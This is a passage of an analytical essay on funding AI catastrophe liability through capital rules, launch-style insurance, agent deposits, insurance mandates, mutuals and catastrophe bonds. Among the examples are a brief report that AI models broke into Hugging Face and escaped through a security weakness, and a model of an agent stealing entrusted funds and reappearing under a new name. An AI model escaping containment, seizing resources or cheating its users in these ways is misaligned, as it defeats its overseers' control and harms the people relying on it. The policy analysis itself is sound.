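The large-bank test covers only one crisis, and many of the banks had faced no binding leverage limit beforehand. This weakness matters more for a capital rule than for a forecast, because the leverage ratio may predict failure less well once every bank has a reason to manage it. The closest evidence on this comes from small US banks, which did face such a limit, and the leverage ratio predicted their failures poorly.

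The argument about small samples applies fully to AI, since there have been no AI catastrophes to fit a model to. But Haldane and Madouros also say that simple rules come from experience, and that a dog catches a frisbee better than a puppy because it has practised. Regulators knew to look at leverage because they had watched thousands of banks fail. They have no such experience with AI operators, so they could easily pick a simple measure that has nothing to do with the danger.

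### Flat charges

Basel III, the package agreed after the crisis, requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposure, including some commitments that do not appear on its balance sheet. A bank with $1 trillion of exposure needs $30 billion, whether it lends to governments or to airlines. It must also meet the risk-weighted rules, so the larger requirement applies. If its assets have an average risk weight of 20%, the 8% rule requires $16 billion and the leverage ratio raises this to $30 billion. If the average is 60%, the 8% rule already requires $48 billion and the leverage ratio makes no difference. (This ignores differences in the kinds of capital that count towards each rule.)

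The first bank can swap some government bonds for airline loans without needing more capital, which is the usual objection to a flat charge. Once its average risk weight passes 37.5%, however, the 8% rule requires more capital than the flat charge does. An AI regulator without usable risk weights would have no such second rule, so an operator that stopped monitoring its users would not need any more capital.

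A percentage charge also needs a base. Total exposure is a rough guide to what a bank could lose, because a bank cannot lose more on a loan than it has lent. An AI company's assets are mostly chips, buildings and cash. A 3% charge on those assets would cost a developer more each time it built a data centre and, like a charge on token revenue, would barely affect small firms with dangerous products. A flat dollar amount, like California's $5 million for driverless-car tests, avoids the problem of choosing a base but burdens small firms much more than large ones. Google could afford a $10 billion requirement that would effectively ban most start-ups.

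Regulators have already set a capital charge for an asset with little history. In December 2022 the Basel Committee gave the riskiest cryptoassets a risk weight of 1,250%. At the minimum capital ratio of 8%, a bank that holds $100 million of such a token needs $100 million of capital. The Committee did not have to estimate how likely the token was to collapse, because its price cannot fall below zero and the capital therefore covers the largest possible loss. The Committee also limited a bank's total holdings of the riskier cryptoassets, generally to 1% of its core capital.

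Banks objected that such a high weight makes the business uneconomic. If capital costs 7 percentage points a year more than debt, as in the earlier example, a token has to earn the bank 7 points more to justify the full charge. US and UK regulators held back from adopting the standard, which was due to take effect in January 2026. In November 2025 the Committee said it would speed up a review of parts of the standard. So even a charge that needs no loss estimate can be challenged once it makes an activity unprofitable.

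The AI equivalent of a 1,250% risk weight would be capital equal to the greatest harm a system could do. The operator of an AI agent that can do nothing except spend up to $1,000 of a customer's money would hold $1,000. The harm from a model that might help someone build a biological weapon has no such limit, so someone would have to set one.

### Naming the disaster

Financial supervisors often set the ceiling by describing a scenario. Each year the US Federal Reserve publishes a hypothetical deep recession and calculates how it would affect the largest banks. In the 2025 version, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by a third. If the scenario would cut a bank's core capital ratio from 12% to 9%, the bank must keep roughly 3 percentage points above its minimum, plus enough for a year of planned dividends. The Federal Reserve does not assign the recession a probability, but it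 needs models to estimate loan losses from unemployment, and it has decades of default data to build them from.

Clearing houses use a cruder scenario. A clearing house stands between the buyers and sellers of financial contracts and pays if one side cannot. Under international standards from 2012, the most complex and internationally important clearing houses must be able to survive the default of the two members that would cost them most, in extreme but plausible markets. Nobody calculates the chance of both defaulting at once. In 2018 a Norwegian power trader defaulted at Nasdaq's Swedish clearing house, and the loss used up about two-thirds of the fund that members had paid into, so a second loss of that size would have emptied it.

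Lloyd's of London is an insurance market in which groups of investors called syndicates sell cover. It gives the syndicates a list of disasters, such as a Los Angeles earthquake or two Atlantic storms in quick succession, and each syndicate reports what it would have to pay. Lloyd's uses the reports mainly to check whether a syndicate is too exposed to one event, and less to calculate its capital.

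In all three cases the supervisor invents the shock, but the exposure comes from records. The bank has a list of its loans, the clearing house knows its members' positions, and the syndicate knows which buildings it insures. A similar test could work for some AI losses. A regulator could require the developer with 10,000 business customers to hold enough capital to survive its model failing everywhere at once. If each customer would lose $100,000, the developer would have to hold $1 billion. Unlike a 99.9% quantile, that amount would not change with the estimated chance of the failure.

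The developer could reduce that charge only by making the failure smaller, for example by releasing updates to a tenth of its customers at a time or helping them keep a backup system. Halving the chance of the failure would not reduce the charge. A scenario charge therefore encourages containment but not prevention, so it is poorly suited to harms that nobody can contain once they start.

Those harms have no records of exposure either. A regulator could imagine a biological attack that kills 1,000 people or one that kills a million. At $3 million a death, the figure that US launch regulators use, the smaller attack would cost $3 billion and the larger $3 trillion. Nothing in an AI company's files would help the regulator choose between the two scenarios.

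Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that guarantee much of the US mortgage market, show how both kinds of rule can fail. US law set their minimum capital at 2.5% of the assets on their balance sheets plus 0.45% of the mortgage securities they had guaranteed for others. It also required their regulator to run a stress test based on a past regional housing bust. Both companies met both requirements at the end of June 2008, and the government took them over that September. The flat percentage was easy to check but far too low, and the scenario was milder than what happened. A rule that needs no probabilities can still fail because someone picked the wrong number, and a later supervisor then has no estimate to correct.

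### How the US insures rocket launches

The closest existing model for AI may be the rule for commercial rocket launches, because it deals with rare, large harm to strangers in an industry with very few past claims. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses the launches, calculates a maximum probable loss for each one, and the operator then buys insurance or otherwise shows that it can pay.

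The rule, *Financial Responsibility* in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), defines the maximum probable loss as the largest loss reasonably expected. Harm to the public counts as reasonably expected if its probability is at least one in ten million. For harm to government property and staff, the threshold is one in 100,000.

In a report to Congress on updating its method, the FAA (2021) described how it had previously turned this definition into a dollar amount. It estimated the number of probable casualties from the areas that debris could hit and their population density, then multiplied that number by 1.5 to account for fires and collapsing buildings near the launch site. It valued each casualty at $3 million and estimated property damage in proportion to the total cost of the casualties. For example, if debris could cause 20 casualties, the factor of 1.5 would raise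 the number to 30, at a cost of $90 million. If property damage were half that amount (an assumed proportion), the total would be $135 million.

The threshold can matter more than any other step. Imagine a launch with three possible accidents:

| Accident | Chance | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Debris hits a few houses | 1 in 500,000 | $60 million |
| Debris hits a crowded beach | 1 in 5 million | $400 million |
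| Debris hits a chemical plant | 1 in 50 million | $3 billion |

At one in ten million, the maximum probable loss is $400 million, and the chemical plant is not counted. An advisory committee, SpARC, has recommended changing the threshold to one in a million, which would reduce the figure to $60 million, while keeping the value of $3 million per casualty. Like a quantile, the launch rule therefore excludes a loss entirely once its probability falls below the threshold, but the threshold is so small that only very unlikely losses are excluded.

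The insurance requirement cannot exceed $500 million, or the most that the world market will sell at a reasonable cost if that is less. At $3 million each, 167 casualties would exhaust $500 million before any property damage. Above the insured amount, the federal government may pay up to another $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars, roughly $4 billion at 2026 prices, but only if Congress approves a plan to do so. Congress has also had to renew this authority from time to time.

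Much of this would transfer to AI, but the step that produces the amount would not.

| Step | Rocket launch | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Find who could be hurt | Flight path, debris and population maps | Anyone whom the model or its users can reach |
| Leave out very unlikely losses | Calculated chance of each accident | No accident model, so no way to decide |
| Count casualties | Population density, with a 1.5 factor for secondary effects | A number the regulator assumes |
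| Put a price on them | $3 million each | The same price would work |
| Add property damage | A proportion of casualty costs | Unsuitable, since a cyberattack can do great damage and hurt nobody |
| Limit the insurance | $500 million, or what the market sells | The same kind of limit would work |

The FAA can do the first three steps without a history of bystander deaths because engineers understand how rockets break up and where the pieces fall, and rockets fail often enough for them to estimate how likely a failure is. A regulator cannot apply a one-in-ten-million threshold to a frontier model when experts cannot say whether the chance of catastrophe is nearer to one in 100 or one in 100,000. Without a usable threshold, the regulator would again have to pick a scenario, and in practice the ceiling would probably set the amount. An AI rule copied from this one might require whatever cover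 insurers would sell, and in 2026 they were selling frontier developers very little.

The launch rule is more useful as a guide to assigning responsibilities. The regulator calculates the amount from data that the operator must supply, and can revise it when new information arrives. The policy must pay victims even if the operator has broken its terms, stopped paying premiums or gone bankrupt. If insurers generally refuse to cover a risk at a reasonable price, the government can cover it from the first dollar, subject to the same approval by Congress. Applied to AI, this provision could leave taxpayers paying for most of the losses, since many insurers are already excluding AI from their policies.

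Insurance for an orbital launch can end 30 days after the payload separates, when most of the danger to people on the ground has passed, but the risk from released model weights has no such end date. The government layer covers later launch claims.

### Deposits by AI agents

Several research teams in 2026 proposed that companies offering AI agents should lock up money before anyone uses the agents. These designs need no catastrophe model because they cover only small losses that a contract defines in advance.

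*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya et al., 2026) presents a working insurance system for AI agents. A provider might promise that its email assistant will write only to people on an approved list. The provider deposits a reserve in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money when set conditions are met, and the software records what the agent does. A user who spots a broken promise posts a small bond and files a claim. An independent verifier then checks the record, and if the verifier confirms the breach, the contract pays a fixed sum. If the provider does not produce the record within three days, the user wins the claim.

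The team tested the system on recorded agent runs that contained 709 cases of rule-breaking or successful attack. It caught 63.6% of them, or 79.8% if the agents logged users' permissions in a structured form, and raised false alarms in about 7% of the clean runs. Detection ranged from over 90% on one set of tests to under 20% on another before the extra logging. The system can check only rules that a computer can apply to a log, and the team did not work out how large the payouts or reserves should be. A dishonest provider could also make its own agent break a promise and claim the reserve for itself before any real victim did.

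*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) requires a bond that covers the largest total that could be owed on all open actions. In one example, an agent that updates a database has a payout cap of $1,000 per failure and a bond of $10,000. The software first tries to undo the damage, for instance by restoring a backup, and the bond then pays for what remains, up to the cap. In a simulation with a database, this roughly halved uncompensated harm compared with a system that had only permission checks and automatic repair. An ordinary escrow account with the same payout rule did equally well, so the blockchain affected who controlled the money but not how much victims received.

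In the simulation, raising the bond from half the payout cap to the full cap cut unpaid harm by about a quarter. Raising it further made no difference while failures were independent, because the cap limited each payout. When failures arrived in bursts, a bond of ten times the cap covered eight simultaneous failures but not sixteen. To account for this accumulation risk, the team tells operators to size the bond by the number of claims that could arrive together.

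Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude stolen data, public leaks, irreversible transfers and physical harm, because nobody can undo them or agree on their cost beforehand. These exclusions cover nearly all the harms that make frontier models worrying. In both designs, the money also goes to a customer who signed up to use the agent, so a stranger whom the agent hurts has no contract to claim under.

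The deposit can be a burden even for small losses. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing markets of autonomous agents, would require a stake of about 3.76 times the value of each high-risk task. It acknowledges that this would shut out small operators and suggests that they pool their stakes. The cost depends heavily on how long the money stays locked. If the operator could earn 12% a year elsewhere, locking up the stake for a day costs about 0.1% of the task's value. Over 30 days the cost rises to 3.7%, which could use up much of the fee.

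Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, simulated a market in which providers must post collateral before they can handle a customer's money. Fewer providers agreed as the required collateral rose, but that response was built into the model, which set the share of providers posting collateral at 90% when the requirement is negligible and 10% when it equals the whole transaction. The simulation reasonably illustrates the trade-off but doesn't show how large it is.

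Could a deposit be so large that it makes cheating more attractive? Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, worked through the question for an agent that can steal what customers entrust to it and then start again under a new name. Suppose the agent must stake an extra $10. If it cheats, it loses the $10. If it stays honest, it bears the cost of keeping the $10 locked up, period after period. When income one period ahead is worth 95% as much as income now, a steady $1 per period is worth $20 today. If locked money costs 2.5% per period, the extra stake costs an honest agent 25 cents a period, or $5 in all, so the stake favours honesty. If it costs 7.5%, honesty costs $15 and cheating only $10, and the larger stake raises the temptation. (This leaves out what the cheat earns after starting again.)

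The paper's main analysis assumes that honest work always stays profitable after paying for the stake, so a stronger temptation to cheat does not turn honest agents into cheats. The paper raises the possibility that a stake large enough to remove that profit would be self-defeating, but leaves this for later research. It also shows that a larger stake never makes an honest agent work harder and can make it work less.

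The same arithmetic gives a rough check on large requirements for AI companies. In the earlier example, funding $10 billion with capital instead of debt cost an operator $700 million a year. Valued at the owners' 12% return, that is a loss of about $5.8 billion in future profits, which reduces what the owners would lose through carelessness. But the requirement also puts $10 billion of their money at risk, so overall they have about $4 billion more to lose. This holds only if the business still makes a profit after paying for the capital, since an operator pushed into steady losses would have few future profits to protect.

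## Letting insurers and investors set the price

Several scholars want to leave the estimate of an AI operator's tail risk to people who lose money when it is wrong. A regulator who sets the operator's capital requirement too low loses no money when a disaster exhausts that capital. An insurer that charges the operator too little has to pay the claims, and one that charges too much loses the customer to a competitor.

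The argument for letting insurers set the price doesn't require them to know the true risk. Suppose an insurer thinks the yearly chance that a developer's model causes a $100 million loss is somewhere between one in 1,000 and one in 50. The expected loss is then between $100,000 and $2 million a year. The insurer can charge $4 million without deciding which end is right. A rival that has examined the model more closely may offer $2.5 million. The price also changes gradually with the risk, whereas a 99.9% quantile can drop suddenly.

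Insurers' record with rare disasters gives the argument some support. Trout reports that around 1980, US nuclear insurers charged premiums that implied a rate of serious reactor accidents about 50 times higher than the main government study had estimated. Later accident data favoured the insurers. But before September 2001, insurers typically covered terrorism in ordinary business policies at no extra charge. Trout concludes that insurers price a danger fairly well once they have thought of it, even if its size is uncertain, and fail badly when they have not.

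### Weil's plan for compulsory cover

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, applies this reasoning to frontier AI. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, was responding to plans for private safety auditors. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors, and Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five auditors. The developer would normally choose and pay its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before 2008. Weil would keep private inspections but have them done by an insurer that pays if the inspection was wrong.

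The government would only set the minimum cover a developer must carry in given circumstances and check that insurers are solvent and follow ordinary conduct rules. The insurer would hire specialists to examine the developer, or contract the work out, and then set a premium and conditions. Weil suggests basing the premium on things an insurer can observe before any loss, such as the computing used to train a model, its results in safety tests and how widely the developer has released it. Policies would run for a year, but the insurer would reassess the developer sooner after a new frontier training run, a release of model weights or an unexpected jump in ability.

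Weil argues that insurers can cover risks whose odds nobody can calculate, because they need only "a price they are prepared to stand behind". They would charge more where the evidence is thin, so a developer could lower its premium by making its systems easier to evaluate. Weil points out that insurers covered satellite launches, cyberattacks and nuclear reactors before they had much loss history.

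Those precedents are weaker than they look. A launch policy covers a satellite whose value the insurer knows, so the worst case has a clear limit. Nuclear operators could not find affordable cover until Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, which backed insurers with government money. According to Trout, governments had to push insurers into the nuclear market and, after 2001, the terrorism market.

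Weil concedes that premiums are a poor measure of the most extreme risks. If two developers each buy a $2 billion policy and each has a 1% annual chance of disaster, the insurer expects to pay $20 million a year on either policy. It therefore charges them the same, even if the first developer's disaster would cost $2 billion and the second's $2 trillion. Raising the second policy's limit to $2 trillion would not help much, because an insurer with $10 billion of capital would go bankrupt after paying the first $10 billion. The insurer is judgment-proof beyond that point, and has no more reason than the developer to care about the remaining losses.

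Very low probabilities also barely affect the price. A one-in-100,000 chance of a full $2 billion claim adds only $20,000 to a fair premium, which is much less than the cost of investigating it. Weil would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the dangers that premiums leave out. (Weil's other remedies for the tail include shared liability, public money and punitive damages for near misses.)

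Weil also argues that largely the same precautions prevent ordinary losses and catastrophes. This is convincing for security and containment. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face got out through a kind of weakness that a far more harmful system could also exploit. The argument is less convincing for biological weapons, because a developer can reduce the everyday claims against it without making its model any better at refusing questions about pathogens.

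Under Weil's plan, the state would not need to judge which models are safe, but it would still have to set the amount of cover, choosing between $500 million and $50 billion. Weil proposes aiming for the harms that private capital can pay for. The amount would then depend on how much cover insurers can supply, and a model's potential harm would affect only the price.

### Trout's narrow mandate

How much cover insurers would supply depends heavily on how the law defines the duty. Trout compares two versions.

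| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers, and businesses that use their models | Only the few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, mostly small, with catastrophes easy to exclude | Named catastrophes that insurers may not exclude |
| Policy limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide cover | Almost any insurer, including a captive | Only insurers with a strong financial rating, and no captives |
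| What Trout expects | Insurers compete for business and wait for claims to show them the true cost | Ordinary insurers refuse, and a specialist insurer has to form |

Trout prefers the narrow mandate. The harms it names would include failures of critical infrastructure, attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and large-scale failures caused by many AI agents acting at once. Insurers usually exclude such harms, so if the law allowed exclusions, the policies would not cover them.

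The high limit is meant to make insurers study how a catastrophe might happen before they sell a policy. An insurer can set a rough price for a $1 million policy and correct it the next year based on the claims it receives. But the first claim on a $2 billion policy could cost more than the insurer has ever collected from that client.

Few insurers would want to sell this coverage. Trout reports that a few might offer limits of up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit. For a $300 million policy, that is $18 million to $30 million a year. Trout expects that insurers would not offer limits much above $500 million, a quarter of the proposed minimum. These figures come from Trout's conversations with insurers, not firm quotes, and insurers have since excluded more AI risks.

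An annual price of 6% to 10% of the limit is high by insurance standards. Cyber policies typically cost 0.05% to 0.5%. At 6% to 10%, premiums would add up to the whole limit in 10 to 17 years. According to Trout, insurers usually aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims, which here would mean expected claims of 2.4% to 6% of the limit each year. But insurers charge extra for unfamiliar dangers, so nobody can infer their estimate of the risk from the price. It could be much lower, and they may not have made one at all.

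### Why captives would empty the mandate

Large companies often meet insurance requirements through a captive, an insurer they own. Suppose the law requires $2 billion of cover and a developer's captive provides it for $20 million a year. The premium moves from one part of the company to another. If it is a tenth of what the risk warrants, no outsider loses money, so no outsider has a reason to check it. A captive has no other customers to reassure, so it also has little need for a good financial rating.

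A captive that held the full $2 billion in safe assets could at least pay victims. But this would be an ordinary capital requirement, with the legislature choosing the amount and nobody outside the company pricing the risk. An insurer normally holds much less than the total of its policy limits because it doesn't expect every client to claim at once. A captive with one client can't spread its risk across clients. Trout adds that only the richest developers could insure themselves this way, leaving smaller rivals to look for cover that might not exist.

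Captives are already spreading through the industry for other purposes. *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth in Captive Insurance* (Naik, 2026) describes their use for physical risks such as damage to buildings and equipment. Weil's plan does not mention captives, but it would need the same ban, since a developer that owns its insurer in effect controls the company judging its risk.

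### A mutual or a compulsory pool

If ordinary insurers won't sell $2 billion of cover and the law bars captive insurers, an insurance mandate could halt frontier AI development. Trout proposes two ways to avoid this.

The first is a mutual, an insurer that the developers would own together. Suppose five developers each need $2 billion of cover and each puts in $400 million, for a total of $2 billion. If one of them causes a $2 billion disaster, the other four will have paid $1.6 billion of the cost, so each member has a financial reason to inspect the others, which a captive's owner does not. The money is also outside any single member's control. In a summary for the Institute for Law & AI, Trout compares this to a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood. Such an insurer gains when one house becomes harder to burn, because the houses next door become safer too.

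*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, by Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026), develops the proposal. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. Part of the argument is that courts are slow and most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers, so nobody investigates what went wrong. All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.

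*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, traces American mutuals to the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. Shipowners' mutual clubs are a closer precedent for AI operators because they cover harm to third parties. The clubs are about 170 years old and insure more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage.

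Both precedents had many members, but a frontier AI mutual would have perhaps five. In the example above, one full claim empties the fund, and the members could refill it only if the disaster had not damaged them too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report by insurers, academics and AI researchers, describes the mutual as a kind of group captive and predicts that traditional insurers will help run it but not supply most of the money.

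Trout's main precedent, nuclear power, is also less exact than it seems. The industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers its members' own property and the cost of outages, while a pool of ordinary insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, covers harm to the public. That pool has priced its risk successfully for decades, but Trout notes that its maximum cover has not grown substantially since 1957 after inflation. Evidently, insurers that price a risk well will not necessarily offer much more cover for it.

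Trout's second solution, a joint underwriting association, resembles that pool. Insurers in such an association share a risk the ordinary market refuses. Trout would have policymakers threaten to form a compulsory one if developers did not create a mutual. If 100 insurers shared a $2 billion policy equally, each could lose at most $20 million. Trout expects the association to charge more than a mutual and to invest less in preventing losses. A mutual returns its surplus to its members, so they lose less when premiums turn out too high.

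The two solutions weaken the original case for leaving the price to the market. Weil relies on competition to stop insurers from overcharging. Trout expects either institution to have a monopoly and sees this as an advantage, because no rival could undercut a careful insurer. But a compulsory pool cannot refuse a reckless client, and the regulator who set it up would have to approve or at least tolerate its prices. In a mutual, the members share the total cost whatever the premium, so the main issue is how much each one contributes. Five competitors would have to settle that among themselves, with no outside price to guide them.

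### How a catastrophe bond works

Investors could supply money that insurers will not. Insurers and reinsurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes similar bonds for AI risk.

1. The sponsor, here an AI developer, sets up a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this transaction.
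2. Investors buy the vehicle's bonds, and the vehicle keeps their money as collateral in safe assets such as government debt.
3. Each year the developer pays the investors a coupon, which works like an insurance premium.
4. If an event defined in the contract occurs (the trigger), the vehicle releases some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage, and the investors lose it.
5. If the bond's term, typically three to five years, ends without a trigger, the investors get their money back.

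Victims of a disaster covered by a catastrophe bond do not have to worry that the payer will go bankrupt, because the investors' money is already set aside. But like an insurance premium, the bond's coupon does not reflect losses above the payout limit. Investors cannot lose more than they put in, so the coupon on a $500 million bond would be the same whether the disaster cost $500 million or $500 billion.

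Reti and Weil estimate the size of a first market. They assume a yearly expected loss of 2% of the collateral, which could mean a 2% chance that investors lose everything. Investors want more than that as compensation for the risk, so the coupon adds the expected loss multiplied by a further number, the risk multiple. Past catastrophe bonds had multiples of roughly 2 to 5, and Reti and Weil use 4 to 6 because the risk is new. The coupon is therefore 2% + (4 × 2%) = 10% at the low end and 2% + (6 × 2%) = 14% at the high end. (Traders usually divide the whole coupon by the expected loss, which makes the multiple here 5 to 7.)

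If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support about $350 million of collateral at a 14% coupon, or $500 million at 10%. Reti and Weil call this a floor and think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. At the same coupon rates, that would cost developers between $300 million and $700 million a year.

The $10 million is a guess at what a developer might be willing to pay, based on its spending on safety and compliance, so the amount of cover comes from a budget rather than an estimate of harm. Even the upper figure is a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement. The bond also costs more than the insurance that Trout's contacts described. For $350 million of cover, the bond costs $35 million to $49 million a year, while the insurance, at 6% to 10%, costs $21 million to $35 million.

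### Where the 2% comes from

The 2% is Reti and Weil's own estimate, and they do not derive it. Repeating the calculation with other values shows that everything else in it depends on this figure.

| Yearly expected loss | Coupon at multiples of 4 to 6 | Collateral that $50 million a year supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.0–1.4% | $3.6 billion–$5 billion |
| 0.5% | 2.5–3.5% | $1.4 billion–$2 billion |
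| 2% | 10–14% | $360 million–$500 million |
| 5% | 25–35% | $140 million–$200 million |

In a working market, investors would replace the 2% with their own estimates. Investors in hurricane risk can do this because specialist firms model storms from more than a century of records. For AI, Reti and Weil propose a Catastrophic Risk Index that would score each developer's safety practices, drawing on evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research. A developer with a bad score would pay a surcharge on top of its base coupon.

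An index could help investors rank developers, but its compilers would not lose money if the scores were wrong. Investors could ignore the scores and demand a higher coupon only if they had better information, and few hedge funds employ people who can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, suggests that the government could help produce the estimates. The government already requires insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter wants the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This could improve estimates of what a given disaster would cost. Calculating an expected loss also requires the probability of the disaster, which the exercise cannot supply because it assumes that the disaster happens. Insurers also lose no money when they misjudge a hypothetical case.

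### Who picks the trigger

The expected loss has no definite value until somebody defines the trigger. Reti and Weil discuss three types:

- A **court judgment** against the developer is accurate but slow. Victims could wait years, and investors would not know whether they had lost their money. Unless the contract also counted settlements, a developer that settled out of court might not trigger the bond at all.
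- A **measurable event**, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources without permission, allows a quick payout, but the event may not match the harm.
- An **industry-wide total** of AI losses avoids arguments over which company was responsible, but it also means that a careful developer's bond could pay out because of a careless rival.

The Hugging Face case shows the problem with measurable events. A trigger based on unauthorised access might have released hundreds of millions of dollars, although the known damage was modest. The same trigger would pay nothing if a terrorist used a model's advice to spread a disease, since the model would not have gained access to anything. Reti and Weil suggest moving the money into escrow after a measurable event and having a court later confirm who is liable. This would protect investors from false alarms, but victims would again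 face delays, and those whose disaster never set off the trigger would still get nothing.

A rival design, the AI risk bond, lets each developer write its own trigger. Its designers argue that nobody can list in advance all the ways an AI system might misbehave, so an official list would soon be out of date. Investors would judge each developer's trigger and demand a higher return if it was poorly defined.

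The designers support this with a small economic model. An investor can put $1 in a safe asset, which will grow to r, or in the bond, which will grow to R unless the trigger occurs, in which case the investor gets nothing. The investor believes that the trigger has probability p and dislikes risk to a degree a. The bond is just worth buying when

(1 − p) × (1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

The left side is the investor's expected satisfaction from the bond, and the right side is the satisfaction from the safe asset. If the safe asset pays 4% (r = 1.04) and a is 1, then R is about 1.059 when p is 1% and about 1.078 when p is 2%, so the developer pays investors about 5.9% and 7.8% respectively.

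The probability comes from investors' beliefs about the AI system's effects on the world. They expect an average effect μ, with a spread s around it, and the trigger occurs if the effect is as bad as a threshold τ or worse:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((μ − τ) ÷ s))

A developer can reduce p, and therefore its costs, by making the system safer, which raises μ. It can also disclose more about the system so that investors are less uncertain, which reduces s. (The second step works only if investors expect the average effect to be better than the threshold.)

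In the model, the price follows what investors believe, but those beliefs are assumed, so the result is not evidence that they are accurate. The designers say that even the developer does not know the true probabilities.

The equations also undermine the plan to let developers write the triggers. A developer that sets a more extreme threshold lowers τ, which reduces p and makes the bond cheaper. Investors lose money only when a trigger occurs, so they should prefer narrow triggers rather than penalise them, as the plan's designers expect. A vague trigger might cost the developer more, because investors cannot tell when they would lose. A precise trigger that almost never occurs would suit the developer and the investors, and the victims would have no part in the negotiation.

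The bonds' designers would have accredited auditors rate both the developers and the triggers. Protection against a worthless trigger would then depend on the auditors, who have no money at stake. If a law required such bonds, a regulator would have to write or approve the triggers.

### What an unsold bond means

Reti and Weil argue that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, this would be a sign that the risk of an AI catastrophe was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also refuse because they want more compensation for a risk that nobody can model. Suppose a bond offers a 14% coupon and nobody buys it. Investors who want a coupon of seven times the expected loss would refuse if they thought the expected loss was above 2%. Investors who want 20 times would refuse if they thought it was above 0.7%. The sponsor could not tell which explanation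 was right from the lack of buyers alone.

Investors also have a reason to refuse that is unrelated to how likely the disaster is. Ordinary catastrophe bonds appeal to them in large part because hurricanes do not usually cause stock-market crashes. Reti and Weil acknowledge that an AI disaster would probably hit AI shares at the same time, so investors who own technology stocks would lose twice. They suggest that investors could buy the bonds and bet against technology stocks, but that hedge costs money, and investors would want a higher coupon to cover it.

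Comparing developers would be more informative. If two developers offered bonds with the same trigger in the same week, and one sold at 11% while the other found no buyers at 14%, neither general ignorance about AI nor the link with the stock market could explain the gap. Investors would have to think the developers differed in some way, although the difference might only be that one had disclosed more. This comparison would require a standard trigger, which the AI risk bond gives up.

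### Why bonds still need underwriting

The July 2026 report by Trout and colleagues concludes that catastrophe bonds "cannot substitute" for safety standards, underwriting (an insurer's examination and pricing of a client) and audits. Such bonds supply only about 0.5% of the cover in the cyber insurance market. Developers know far more about their systems than investors do, and the risk assessment needed before a bond can be sold is expensive. The report still includes bonds as one possible layer of cover for AI catastrophes. Weil is one of its many co-authors, though a listed author does not necessarily agree with every claim in it.

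The bonds are expensive partly because investors must put up all the money in advance. Suppose ten companies each want $100 million of cover, and each has an independent 1% chance of a full loss in a year. An insurer that held $100 million could pay every claim in 99.6% of years, because two losses rarely fall in the same year. Ten bonds would tie up $1 billion. According to the AI risk bond proposal, this saving in capital mostly disappears for rare and severe AI failures, and full collateral pays victims when an insurer might be bankrupt. If all ten companies ran the same model and it failed everywhere at once, the insurer could pay a tenth of the claims and the bonds could pay all of them.

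That is a good reason to use bonds for the largest losses that investors are willing to fund, but someone still has to assess the risk. A developer that sponsored a bond would have to pay specialists to examine its models and describe the danger to investors. If the specialists' work was good enough to persuade investors, an insurer could use it too.

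## Covering the worst losses by shared liability, public money or safety rules

The worst AI harms could exceed the limit of any insurance policy on offer. For a sense of the scale, Trout and colleagues put the direct health losses from COVID-19 in the United States at more than $10 trillion. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate of $16 trillion for the pandemic's whole cost to the country. Microsoft, one of the richest companies in AI, reported total assets of $619 billion in June 2025, about one twenty-sixth of the larger estimate.

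Much of the $16 trillion COVID figure is the value economists place on lives. About 1.2 million Americans died, and at the $10 million per life that US agencies commonly use, those deaths come to $12 trillion. Courts usually award less for a death, but even a tenth of the $16 trillion would be more than twice Microsoft's assets.

Insurers could not make up the difference. Weil said in the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. All US property and casualty insurers together have roughly $1 trillion of capital, which also has to back their policies on houses, cars and factories.

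A regulator could still demand $16 trillion of capital. Capital cost 7 percentage points more than debt in the earlier example, and at that rate the requirement would cost a developer $1.1 trillion a year, which would amount to a ban. A smaller requirement would give the owners something to lose, but most of the loss from a disaster on this scale would fall on other people. Weil also points to harms that no payment could compensate, such as human extinction or a catastrophe that stops the courts from working.

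### The Price-Anderson Act

Congress addressed a milder version of this problem in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which requires reactor owners to pay for radioactive damage to the public, but only up to a limit. The current amounts are in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

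| Layer | Who pays | Amount | When the money is due |
|---|---|---|---|
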